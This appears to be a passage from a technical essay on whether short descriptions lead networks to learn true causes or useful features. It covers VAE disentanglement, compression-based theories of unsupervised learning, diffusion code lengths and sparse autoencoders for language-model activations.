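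- **A shape at a random position.** The images had 8 × 8 pixels, and the network had 100 hidden units with random starting positions in a two-dimensional implicit space. After 25 passes through 400 images, each unit responded to shapes in one neighbourhood of the image, and its activity fell off smoothly with distance. Together the units covered all the positions.
- **A shape with a random position and orientation.** With three implicit coordinates per unit, the network took 60 passes through 1,000 images. It again formed a population code that allowed accurate reconstruction.
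- **A horizontal or vertical bar at a random position.** The implicit space had only two dimensions. One group of units moved to one corner and represented horizontal bars, and another moved to the opposite corner and represented vertical ones. Some units ended up far from every bump and played no part in the code.

In the first experiment the causes were the horizontal and vertical position of the shape, but no unit represented either one alone. Each unit responded to a particular combination of both, and the responses of neighbouring units overlapped. Training had minimised description length here too, so step 2 depends on how the sender codes the hidden activities. Someone must choose that code before training, and the choice shapes the features.

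Even if we treat the two coordinates of the bump's centre as the real hidden variables, the objective does not favour giving each cause, such as horizontal position, its own coordinate. The height of the bump depends only on distances in the implicit space, and rotating the whole space leaves every distance and every message length unchanged.

### Whether the causes are independent

Step 3 is true of most of the data researchers use to test disentanglement, because they generated the data that way. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that the true factors of synthetic data "happen to be independent by construction". Real data more likely come from a complex process with many more factors than the network has hidden variables, so the network can at best learn a summary of those factors.

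Real causes are also often correlated, as age and grey hair are in photographs of faces. A network that codes its variables separately can then get a shorter description by mixing the causes than by giving each cause its own variable. For example, if two Gaussian causes have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, coding them separately takes 0.21 bits more than coding them together. Their sum and difference are independent, so the network can save those bits by using one variable for the sum and the other for the difference.

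### Rotating the hidden variables

Step 4 can fail even when the causes are independent and the sender codes each variable separately. The usual variational autoencoder has a *round* Gaussian prior, under which the probability of a hidden state depends only on its distance from zero. Suppose we apply the same rotation to all the hidden states and change the decoder so that it first undoes the rotation. The prior and the decoder's predictions stay the same, so every input keeps its probability p(x). If we rotate the encoder's distributions too, the free energy also stays the same.

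*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves both statements and illustrates them with faces. Suppose three hidden variables record the direction a face points (a), its skin brightness (s) and its hair length (h). After one rotation, the first variable becomes 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h, and the other two become similar mixtures. The network reconstructs faces exactly as well as before, but none of its variables has a simple meaning.

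Variational autoencoders nevertheless prefer some rotations in practice, because the encoder can only add independent noise to each hidden variable. Rotating the hidden variables would usually make this noise correlated, which the encoder can't represent.

Rolínek and colleagues work through an example with two hidden variables, x and y, and a decoder that turns them into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the encoder's noise has standard deviations σ_x and σ_y, it adds

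50σ_x² + 3σ_y²

to the expected squared error. The coefficients are the sums of the squared weights from each variable. Halving either standard deviation takes one more bit, so a fixed number of bits fixes the product P = σ_xσ_y. For a given P, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) P, or 24.5P. The encoder reaches it by recording x about four times as precisely as y, since errors in x do more damage.

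Rotating the hidden variables by 45 degrees changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to 52.4P. Both variables now matter about equally, so the encoder can't save bits by recording one of them roughly. Returning the error to its old level takes 1.1 more bits per input.

When x changes, the three outputs move together in one direction, and when y changes they move in another. The coefficients 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of these movements. Rotating the hidden variables changes the lengths and the angle between the movements, but not the area of the parallelogram they span. For a fixed area, the product of the lengths is smallest, and so the description is shortest, when the movements are perpendicular. In the example they are 109 degrees apart, so rotating the hidden variables about 5 degrees further would shorten the description by another 0.08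 bits.

For a linear decoder fitted to data, the perpendicular movements lie along the principal components if the data vary by a different amount along each component. This is how the variational gap aligns hidden variables with principal components in linear networks, an effect that Lucas and colleagues had also analysed. Rolínek and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear decoders by treating the decoder as linear near each input. Their proof relies on this approximation and also assumes that the network has settled into using some variables precisely and ignoring the rest. The second assumption held for more than 90% of training on all five of their data sets.

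They tested the explanation by giving some networks an encoder with correlated noise, which removes the restriction. The table shows average disentanglement scores, where 1 is best. In the first two data sets, the causes are the two coordinates of a point in a square. The third, *dSprites*, contains simple shapes that vary in properties such as size and position.

| Data | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Autoencoder without noise |
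|---|---|---|---|
| Square, linear embedding | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square, nonlinear embedding | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The networks with independent noise scored higher on all three, and their decoders' movements were also closer to perpendicular. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the best average on dSprites was only 0.33.

In these networks, the approximation determines the features. People introduced independent noise mainly because it is convenient to compute, which is why "by accident" appears in the title of the paper. A restricted encoder does add real bits to the message, so one rotation gives the shortest message. A better encoder would remove this difference in length, although the model of the data would be just as good.

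Principal components also need not be causes. Suppose two independent causes with equal variances move the data equally far, in directions 45 degrees apart. The principal components correspond to the sum and the difference of the causes, so each hidden variable responds equally strongly to both. If the directions are perpendicular instead, every rotation also gives perpendicular movements, and the rotations tie again.

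### β-VAE and a test with 12,000 networks

The β-VAE, which multiplies the rate term of its loss by β, became the best-known attempt to obtain disentangled variables without labels. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) presented it in *β-VAE* as a way to discover interpretable, factorised representations from raw images. They used values of β above 1, reasoning that a stronger pull towards a prior with independent variables would limit how much information the code could carry and make its variables independent too.

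The prior can't explain the alignment by itself, because the variables of a round Gaussian remain independent when it is rotated. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offered a further explanation based on rate and distortion. A network limited to few bits keeps only its most valuable variables, so they proposed starting with a small capacity and raising it during training to let the network learn the causes one at a time. They also suspected that restricting the noise to be independent caused the alignment, and Rolínek and colleagues' analysis supports this.

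*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising β brings the hidden variables closer to independence given the input, but worsens reconstruction. Independence given the input describes the encoder's noise for a single input, and is a different property from independence over the whole data set.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) begins its test of the whole approach with a theorem. For any prior with two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many ways to recombine the variables so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the new set has exactly the same distribution as the old. A decoder can undo the recombination, so a model built on the new variables can generate the same data as a model built on the old ones. If a method's variables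 match the causes in one model, they are entangled with the causes in the other, and no amount of unlabeled data can show which model is true.

For a round Gaussian prior, a rotation is enough to recombine the variables. Other priors require extra steps. If the variables are uniform between 0 and 1, for instance, we can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate them, and convert them back. The theorem therefore rules out a general proof that short descriptions lead to true causes, but a method could still succeed on particular data if it prefers certain solutions and the data happen to fit that preference.

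To see how often that happens, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 networks. These covered six variants of the variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE, with six strengths of regularization for each variant, 50 random starting points and seven data sets. Every network had the same architecture and ten hidden variables. They then scored the networks with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true causes.

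- The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. The objective and the regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.
- No method was consistently the best, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.
- Settings chosen on one data set and measure did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and measure stayed the same. This fell to 54.9% when both changed, which is little better than chance.

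Locatello and colleagues compared the networks' disentanglement with their reconstruction error, rate and evidence lower bound, all of which can be computed without knowing the true causes. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, so a shorter description was not a reliable sign that a network had found the causes. We would expect this if many different codes have nearly the same length.

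They also found a weakness in step 2. Most of the methods made the *sampled* hidden variables less correlated as regularization increased, but the encoder's *means*, which researchers normally use as the features, generally became more correlated. Nearly collapsed variables could produce this result. Suppose the mean of one variable is always a hundredth of the mean of another. The two means are perfectly correlated, but the correlation almost disappears after the encoder adds noise of standard deviation 1 to the smaller one. Since the sender transmits samples, this redundancy takes hardly any bits.

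The negative results also have limits. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better outside it, and their data sets were mostly simple artificial images. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up, reports that measures of disentanglement differ systematically and do not always classify the same representations as disentangled.

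*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) attributes the successes to the data. The reconstruction cost determines which images count as similar. If moving a shape a little changes few pixels and moving it further changes more, distances between images reflect differences in the shape's position, and the network can learn position as a feature. The paper argues that such matches between pixel distances and the chosen causes are accidental, and describes how to construct data sets in which they don't hold.

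### Decoders with perpendicular effects

Some later theory asks which data would let a variational autoencoder succeed. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, study nonlinear decoders with very little noise. They conclude that, with the best factorial encoder, the free energy exceeds −log p(x) by approximately

Σ log (length of each variable's effect) − log (volume that the effects span)

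Here a variable's effect is the direction and distance the output moves when that variable changes slightly. The quantity that was 0.08 bits before the final turn in the two-variable example is zero when the variables' effects are perpendicular. Training therefore favours decoders whose variables have perpendicular effects, which can help the network find the true causes if their effects are also perpendicular.

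In one experiment, Reizinger and colleagues generated data with three causes whose effects were perpendicular. The network recovered the causes well, but did worse when the researchers distorted the data so that the effects were no longer perpendicular. They also used images of shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. The best network's hidden variables had correlations of 0.996, 0.989, 0.933 and 0.989 with these causes.

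These results are much better than those of most earlier tests, but the conditions were favourable. Reizinger and colleagues left out shape type and rotation, which are known to cause problems. In both experiments they also gave the network a prior of the same type as the true distribution of the causes. These priors weren't rotationally symmetric, which may have helped with the alignment. Reizinger and colleagues suspect that they succeeded because they chose data that fit the theory, whereas the data used by Locatello and colleagues did not.

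*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) disputes their proof. According to Allen, one step assumes that the difference between two squared lengths is never larger than the squared length of the difference. This fails for the numbers 2 and 1, since the difference between their squares is 3 and the square of their difference is 1. Allen also objects that the proof drops a term without justification. The formula may still be right. It holds for linear decoders as their noise goes to zero. When Reizinger and colleagues fixed a nonlinear decoder and trained only the encoder, the free energy approached the predicted value.

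Allen's own analysis, revised in April 2026, shows that perpendicular effects are not enough. He calls a model disentangled if the distribution of its noiseless outputs splits into independent factors, one for each hidden variable. He proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold almost everywhere:

- The effects of different hidden variables are perpendicular.
- The length of each variable's effect doesn't depend on the values of the other variables.

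Polar coordinates satisfy only the first condition. If one hidden variable sets a point's distance from the centre and another sets its angle, changing each one moves the point in perpendicular directions. But the same small change of angle moves a point further if it is far from the centre, so the second condition fails.

Allen shows that independent noise in the encoder encourages both conditions. For a Gaussian decoder, an exact formula links the encoder's best noise to the decoder's first and second derivatives, averaged over the hidden states that the encoder draws. If the noise is independent, this average must contain no interactions between variables. But interactions at individual points can cancel out in the average, and the formula gives the second condition only approximately. Allen suggests that this is why disentanglement is unreliable in practice. A larger β widens the encoder's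 noise, so the conditions apply over larger regions, which would explain why increasing β tends to help disentanglement.

His experiments on dSprites agree with this. With independent noise, disentanglement broadly increased with β, while with correlated noise he saw no clear trend. On photographs of faces, the two kinds of encoder produced images of similar quality, so the alignment of the variables did not noticeably affect how well the network modelled the data. Allen also lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training, which gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

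Allen also proves that if the true process and the learned decoder both meet the two conditions and produce the same distribution, the network recovers the true factors up to their order and sign, apart from certain special cases. This doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, whose theorem allows any process. But the true factors in Allen's theory are the independent components of the data, which may not be its causes. In the example of two causes that move the data in directions 45 degrees apart, the theory treats the sum and the difference as the factors to recover. That is reasonable for summarising the data, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what produced it.

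### Side information

Another way to break the tie is to observe something besides the data. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) prove that a network can recover independent causes from a nonlinear mixture using an additional variable, such as the time of each observation. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to variational autoencoders. They prove that no fixed prior is enough to determine the hidden variables, so they let the prior depend on the additional variable, which could also be a class label.

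A recording in two parts shows why this works. Suppose two independent Gaussian causes have variances of 1 and 4 in the first part and 4 and 1 in the second. With only the first part, a network could rescale the causes to equal variances and then rotate them without making them correlated. No single rescaling makes the variances equal in both parts, so a rotated pair is correlated in at least one of them. Rotating the original causes by 45 degrees, for example, adds 0.32 bits to the separate code in each part.

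In this example, description length favours the true causes even without restrictions on the encoder. Sender and receiver both know which part of the recording an input comes from, so they can use a different prior for each part. Only the true causes, up to their order and scale, are independent under both priors. Step 4 then follows for linear mixtures of such causes.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear decoders that never map two hidden states to the same output. The additional variable must take enough different values with sufficiently varied effects on the prior. For five causes whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires 11 such values. The network can then recover each cause up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale, provided the encoder can represent the exact posterior. Gaussian causes whose means change but whose variances don't are an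 exception, because rotating them still leaves them independent at every value of the additional variable.

They tested this on artificial recordings with five causes, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The network given the segment labels reached an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true causes. An ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and another variant designed for disentanglement all failed to recover the causes. The comparison shows how much the labels help, but they were also the kind of information the theorem requires.

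Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that their result also covered discrete data. They withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible for discrete data. The guarantees for continuous data apply only as the amount of data grows without limit. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither these results nor those of Hyvärinen and colleagues show how many samples are needed in practice.

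## Whether bits saved measure usefulness

A network can be useful even if its hidden variables don't match the causes of the data. Researchers often train a network on unlabeled data and then reuse its features for another task, such as recognising objects, for which they have few labels. The training objective doesn't include the second task, so it isn't obvious why a shorter description of the data should help with it.

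### Compressing two data sets together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a general answer in a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. If unlabeled data X and task data Y are compressed as a single file, a good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten its description of Y. The joint file should therefore be no longer than the two separate files combined, and the number of bits saved measures the structure that X and Y share.

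The argument has four premises:

1. Predicting data and compressing them are the same problem.
2. The compressor is good enough to find whatever X and Y share.
3. X and Y do share something. If X is pure noise, no method can learn anything useful from it.
4. Training a large neural network approximates a search for the shortest program that prints the data.

The second premise holds exactly only for an ideal, uncomputable compressor that reaches the Kolmogorov complexity, K. Its output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than any other compressor's, because it can always use the other compressor's file plus a program that unpacks it. Sutskever describes this as having low *regret*, meaning that nobody else could have gained much more from the unlabeled data.

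For the task, the quantity that matters is K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that prints Y when it can read X. Neural networks can't take a whole data set as input in this way. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, explains why they don't have to:

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + a term that grows only with the logarithm of the total

Compressing everything together is therefore nearly as good as compressing Y when X is available. The post also describes a short program for labels that trains a network on X, which takes little code because X is already available. The program then needs only the weights of a small classifier and corrections for any wrong labels. Without X, it would have to include the weights of the whole network.

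Sutskever wanted to test this on images, because the abilities of language models have simpler explanations. OpenAI had trained a network called iGPT in 2020 to predict each pixel of an image from the earlier ones. Researchers then trained a linear classifier on the activations of one of its layers, a test called a *linear probe*. Networks that predicted pixels better also classified images more accurately on this test. The method reached 99% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and on the larger ImageNet it came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time.

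These results support the argument, but they don't test the ideal compressor. Sutskever conceded that "still lots of waving of hands is needed" and that the theory doesn't explain why a linear classifier should be enough. The shortest program might contain all the relevant structure in a form that is slow to extract. The theory also leaves out running time, which Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity takes into account.

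### Ten bits in ten thousand

Suppose a photograph takes 10,000 bits to describe, and a label naming its main object from 1,024 equally common kinds takes another 10. A network that recognises the object makes the separate label unnecessary, which saves 10 of the 10,010 bits, or about 0.1%. If another network predicts the texture of grass and fabric slightly better and shortens the photograph's description by 0.2%, it saves 20 bits. The second network is better by description length, even though it can't recognise anything.

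The example is an objection to applying Sutskever's theorem to real networks, but not to the theorem itself, because an ideal compressor would make both savings. Suppose X contains a million such photographs and Y contains labels for another thousand photographs, which are given. X takes 10 billion bits and the labels take 10,000. A compressor that comes within a millionth of the best possible total could still have learned nothing that helps with the labels. In practice, training often uses X alone, so the labels don't contribute to the total.

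Recognising the object may also shorten the code for the photograph itself, since a network that has identified a zebra can predict stripes. A 10-bit label saves an ideal decoder at most 10 bits, but it can save a limited decoder more. In the earlier example of two distant clusters, a 1-bit label shortened the rest of the message by 2.35 bits for a sender who could otherwise use only a single Gaussian. This may be why iGPT learned useful features, but it also means that a feature's value in bits depends on the decoder's weaknesses as well as on the feature's meaning.

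### Evidence from images

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model's description length is a poor measure of the quality of the images it generates. Suppose an excellent model is mixed with white noise, so that 99% of the generated images are noise. The mixture still gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so describing an image takes at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, extra bits. That is small compared with the differences between models of CIFAR-10, which can be thousands of bits per image. Conversely, a model that reproduces stored training images with imperceptible noise generates convincing images but needs a very large number of bits to describe new ones.

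The mixture isn't a problem for feature learning, though. When the mixture classifies a real image, the excellent model determines nearly all of the answer because it gives the image a much higher probability than the noise does. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a model on the application they want it for.

A *diffusion model*'s code length can be divided according to what the bits describe. Its encoder adds noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The chain of noisy images serves as the hidden state, so the usual variational bound applies. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained one with 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and measured its code length at 3.75 bits per colour value, or about 11,500 bits per image. The first 5,500 or so are enough to reconstruct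 the image with a typical error of 0.95 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The other 6,000 describe differences that nobody can see. Identifying which of the ten classes an image belongs to takes 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the total.

Ho and colleagues also compared two training objectives. Training on the true bound gave a code length of at most 3.70 bits per value and a Fréchet Inception Distance of 13.51, where lower is better. A simplified objective, which gives less weight to removing the last traces of noise, gave 3.75 bits and a distance of 3.17. The second model produced better pictures but used about 150 more bits per image. This comparison is stronger evidence than the artificial mixture because both models came from ordinary training. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) likewise reports that models with shorter code lengths often have slightly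 worse distances.

A model can produce good images without learning useful features. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split photographs from TinyImageNet into principal components and trained a classifier on only some of them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which account for 90% of the variation in pixels, and 55% with the bottom components, which account for only 20%. An autoencoder trained on squared error learns the top components first and the bottom ones far more slowly, so it learns the features most useful for recognition last.

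They then trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes, with one of each pair also trained to predict the class labels. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An autoencoder could therefore learn good features and still reconstruct well, but training on reconstruction alone did little to encourage those features.

The mismatch grows with cluttered backgrounds, higher resolution and finer distinctions between classes. For images without backgrounds, a code with a fifth as many dimensions as the input serves both purposes well.

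These experiments measure squared error, which isn't quite the same as counting bits. With fixed decoder noise, describing a direction that varies little saves few or no bits, as in the earlier linear model. But if the noise is much smaller than the variation in every direction, describing even the low-variance directions accurately can save many bits. The results therefore count most clearly against squared error with a fixed noise level. They don't contradict iGPT, which predicted exact pixel values.

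### Categories in language models

Text has less imperceptible detail than images, so we might expect short descriptions of text to keep more of the meaning. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares over 40 models, most of them language models, with people's judgements about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The judgements came from 1970s psychology experiments.

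They grouped each model's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the words, into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters from the best layer scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large has only 340 million parameters but scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models did worse at matching people's judgments of which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name and compared this with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

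To compare how models and people compress, Shani and colleagues added two quantities: the number of bits an item's category gives about which item it is, and the average squared distance between embeddings and the centre of their category. The models' clusters always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively and lose meaning, while people keep categories that are less efficient but more flexible.

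The comparison doesn't establish that conclusion. The distances are between the model's own embeddings, and the clustering method chooses groups to make those distances small. Human categories weren't chosen that way, so they would probably score worse even if the model had learned human concepts well. The low typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference, but they don't show that compression caused it. The total also doesn't measure how briefly a model describes text. Shani and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the total and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

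*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) suggests that a short hidden code should help with text when topics, plans and style take few bits to describe but largely determine what follows. This is plausible for a limited network. But an ideal decoder can save at most one bit for each bit it receives, whether that bit describes the topic or the spelling of a surname. A bit about the topic is more useful only because a network can use it more easily or because readers care more about the topic.

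### Discarding detail before modelling

One reply is to remove the detail before training the generative model. In *latent diffusion*, an autoencoder turns each image into a smaller array of numbers, and a diffusion model then learns to generate those arrays, so it doesn't have to describe every pixel. According to *Preserve to Compress* (2026), compact arrays take less computation to model but can lose details, while larger ones give better reconstructions but make the diffusion model harder to train with a fixed amount of computation.

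Even if we remove imperceptible detail from an image, its meaning accounts for few of the remaining bits. Dropping the last 6,000 bits from Ho and colleagues' encoding of a CIFAR-10 image raises the class label's share only from 0.03% to 0.06%.

Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Latents (UL)*, made the number of bits in the code explicit. Their encoder adds a fixed amount of noise to its output, so the code has limited precision. One diffusion model acts as the prior and provides an upper bound on the rate, and another acts as the decoder. A *loss factor* multiplies the reconstruction cost, so raising it makes the network put more bits in the code. They then trained new generators of two sizes on the codes. These are results for 512 × 512 photographs, with Fréchet Inception Distances in the last three columns:

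| Loss factor | Bits per pixel | Bits per image | Reconstructions | Small generator | Medium generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.035 | 9,200 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.059 | 15,500 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 1.7 | 0.083 | 21,800 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 2.1 | 0.116 | 30,400 | 0.27 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

More bits always improved the reconstructions, but the small generator did best with the fewest bits and the medium one with somewhat more. The best number of bits therefore depends on the model that will use the code.

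Another comparison supports the description-length account, because the shorter of two codes with similar reconstruction quality was easier to model. The network needed 0.39 bits per pixel with a simple Gaussian prior and 0.079 with a diffusion prior. The generator trained on the longer code scored 2.5, which is worse than the 1.4 achieved with the shorter one.

The objective doesn't weight all bits of the image equally. Heek and colleagues give less weight to the decoder's errors on fine detail, so training puts less pressure on the network to encode that detail. They also retrained the generator with a similar weighting, because a prior trained on the unweighted bound produced poor images. Both choices reflect a judgement about what matters to viewers, which can be wrong for some images. With few bits, small text became unreadable, although a viewer might care about it more than anything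 else in the picture.

### Choosing what counts as an error

Another reply is to change the distortion measure. A *perceptual loss* compares two images by the activities they produce in another network, and an *adversarial loss* uses a network trained to tell real images from reconstructions. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues, 2026) studied how these losses change the code of a variational autoencoder.

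Their main theorem on perceptual losses uses the fact that if the comparison network enlarges differences between images by at most a factor L, images that are close in pixels are also close in its features. The reverse need not hold, because two images of grass with different blades may have nearly the same features. Any code that keeps pixel error within a limit therefore keeps feature error within L² times that limit, and a shorter code may also meet the feature limit. With the limit rescaled in this way, an ideal code needs no more bits under the perceptual loss than under pixel error.

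The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use fewer bits, so Strano and colleagues tested whether it does, using two architectures, two data sets and three kinds of loss. They kept the overall scale of the reconstruction loss constant while gradually replacing squared pixel error with the other loss. The rate fell in every configuration.

They also held the rate fixed and examined how the bits were distributed among the hidden variables. In a linear model, the best noise variance for a hidden variable is β/(β + 2c), where c is the weight on errors in that variable in the distortion measure. With β = 1 and c = 12, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variable is fairly precise. With c = 0, the standard deviation is 1, the same as the prior's, and the variable carries no information. In the trained networks, perceptual and adversarial losses spread the precision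 more evenly over the hidden variables than pixel error did.

This reply keeps the mathematics of rate and distortion intact, and it lets ten bits about an object matter more than a thousand bits about grass. But someone has to choose c. A common perceptual loss uses VGG, a network trained to classify labelled photographs. With that loss, an objective that seemed to use no labels depends on them through the distortion measure.

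### Predicting features instead of pixels

The last reply is to model the features of an existing network instead of pixels. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) describes several ways of doing this in image generators. Some align an autoencoder's code with features from a pretrained network, and others replace the autoencoder's encoder with the pretrained network.

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) took the second approach. They froze a pretrained encoder, trained a decoder to turn its features back into images, and trained a diffusion model to generate the features. The table compares encoders by the Fréchet Inception Distance of their reconstructions and by how well a linear probe recognises objects in ImageNet photographs.

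| Encoder | What its training rewards | Reconstruction | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | Reconstructing images | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2 | Matching images to text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | Similar features for altered copies of an image | 0.49 | 84.5% |

MAE gave the best reconstructions, but DINOv2 gave the best generated images. Reconstruction error therefore predicted both recognition and generation poorly. The encoders differ in size and design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

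MAE shows that a network can learn useful features by reconstructing images if part of each image is hidden. Balestriero and LeCun proved for linear networks that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference to recognition, whereas hiding patches can help. The best patch size varied between data sets, and on images of Arabic digits, masking made recognition worse unless it hid single pixels. Without knowing the task, one can check whether a type of noise will change the features, but not whether it will improve them.

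The results of Zheng and colleagues also show that a code can be useful without being short. Their features for one image consist of 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, as many as in a 256 × 256 colour image. Stable Diffusion's code has only 4,096. The larger code was harder to model at first. A standard diffusion network scored 23.08 with it and 7.13 with Stable Diffusion's, where lower is better. After they widened part of the network and made other changes, the larger code's score fell to 1.51. These counts of numbers don't measure code length in bits, but nothing in the method rewards a short code.

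Description length alone can't determine which features a network should learn, because a network that sets its own prediction targets can give every image the same features and describe them in zero bits. Balestriero and LeCun explain that such methods therefore need a term that keeps the features of different images apart, along with examples of images that should have similar features. Someone has to choose those examples. For example, treating a picture and a recoloured copy as equivalent helps a network recognise bananas, but it discards the information needed to tell whether they are ripe.

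## Sparse features of language models as short descriptions

In recent years researchers have trained autoencoders on the internal activations of language models. They usually want to interpret the features the autoencoder learns rather than reuse them for another task, and they hope each feature stands for a single idea that the language model uses.

### Activations as data

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers for every token in a text. In GPT-2 small, released in 2019, the vector has 768 numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. This works because few concepts are present at once.

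A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover those directions without any labels:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one layer for each token.
2. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives the hidden activations z.
3. The decoder multiplies each hidden activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. The set of directions is called the *dictionary*.
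4. Training changes both matrices to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

An ordinary autoencoder has fewer hidden units than input dimensions. *Position* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder can have more, but only a few may be active for any one input. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, with a network that finds the coefficients in a single pass.

The penalty in step 4 is the *L1* penalty, which penalizes the size of the activations. Other versions limit *L0*, the average number of active features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the L1 penalty as a limited budget for which features compete. However, L1 doesn't measure code length in bits. It penalizes an activation of 10 ten times as much as an activation of 1, although a fixed-length code uses the same number of bits for both. L0 avoids this problem but counts every active feature equally, even though rarer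 features take more bits to name. A feature that is active on one token in 10 takes 3.3 bits, while one that is active on one token in 10,000 takes 13.3. Neither penalty changes when the dictionary gets wider, although each active feature then takes more bits to name.

There is a case in which counting active features is exactly right. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from a prior under which every feature is active with the same probability π, and active values are spread evenly over a range of width V. For a fixed dictionary and decoder noise of variance σ², the most probable code then minimises half the squared error plus λ times the number of active features, with

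λ = σ² ln [(1 − π)V/π]

If features become half as common, λ should rise by about 0.69σ². People who train sparse autoencoders normally set λ by trial and error. Real features differ widely in how often they are active.

### Choosing the autoencoder with the shortest message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to count bits directly. In their version of the game, the sender transmits the decoder once and then the hidden activations for each token. The receiver ends up with an approximation of x. There is no residual message, so the sender and receiver have to agree on how much error they will tolerate. If L0 features out of D are active and each value takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

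L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

They applied this to an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per value, the autoencoder needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 original numbers takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. They give 13,993 bits for this case.

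Both comparisons need correcting. Naming one of all possible 128-token texts takes 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 2,006, and the published figure looks like 7 times 1,999 instead of 7 plus 1,999. The autoencoder's description is still shorter than the corrected figure. The comparison with the original numbers is less secure. The autoencoder reproduces only 93% of their variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison "slightly unfair". But R bits per number can reduce the squared error to 1/4^R of the variance, so an error of 7% needs only 1.92 bits per number, or at most 1,473 in all. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from accepting a rougher copy. Another correction favours the autoencoder. The formula counts the order of the active features, which doesn't need to be sent, and leaving it out shortens the message to about 1,102 bits.

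Short messages alone would not make the features readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition, *independent additivity*: people must be able to understand each feature separately and get the explanation of the whole by adding up the parts. A decoder that sums directions meets it, and one that mixes features nonlinearly generally doesn't. They then choose among autoencoders as follows:

1. Set a tolerance, either for the squared error or for how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the true activation.
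2. Train autoencoders of different widths and sparsities that all meet it.
3. Round the hidden activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
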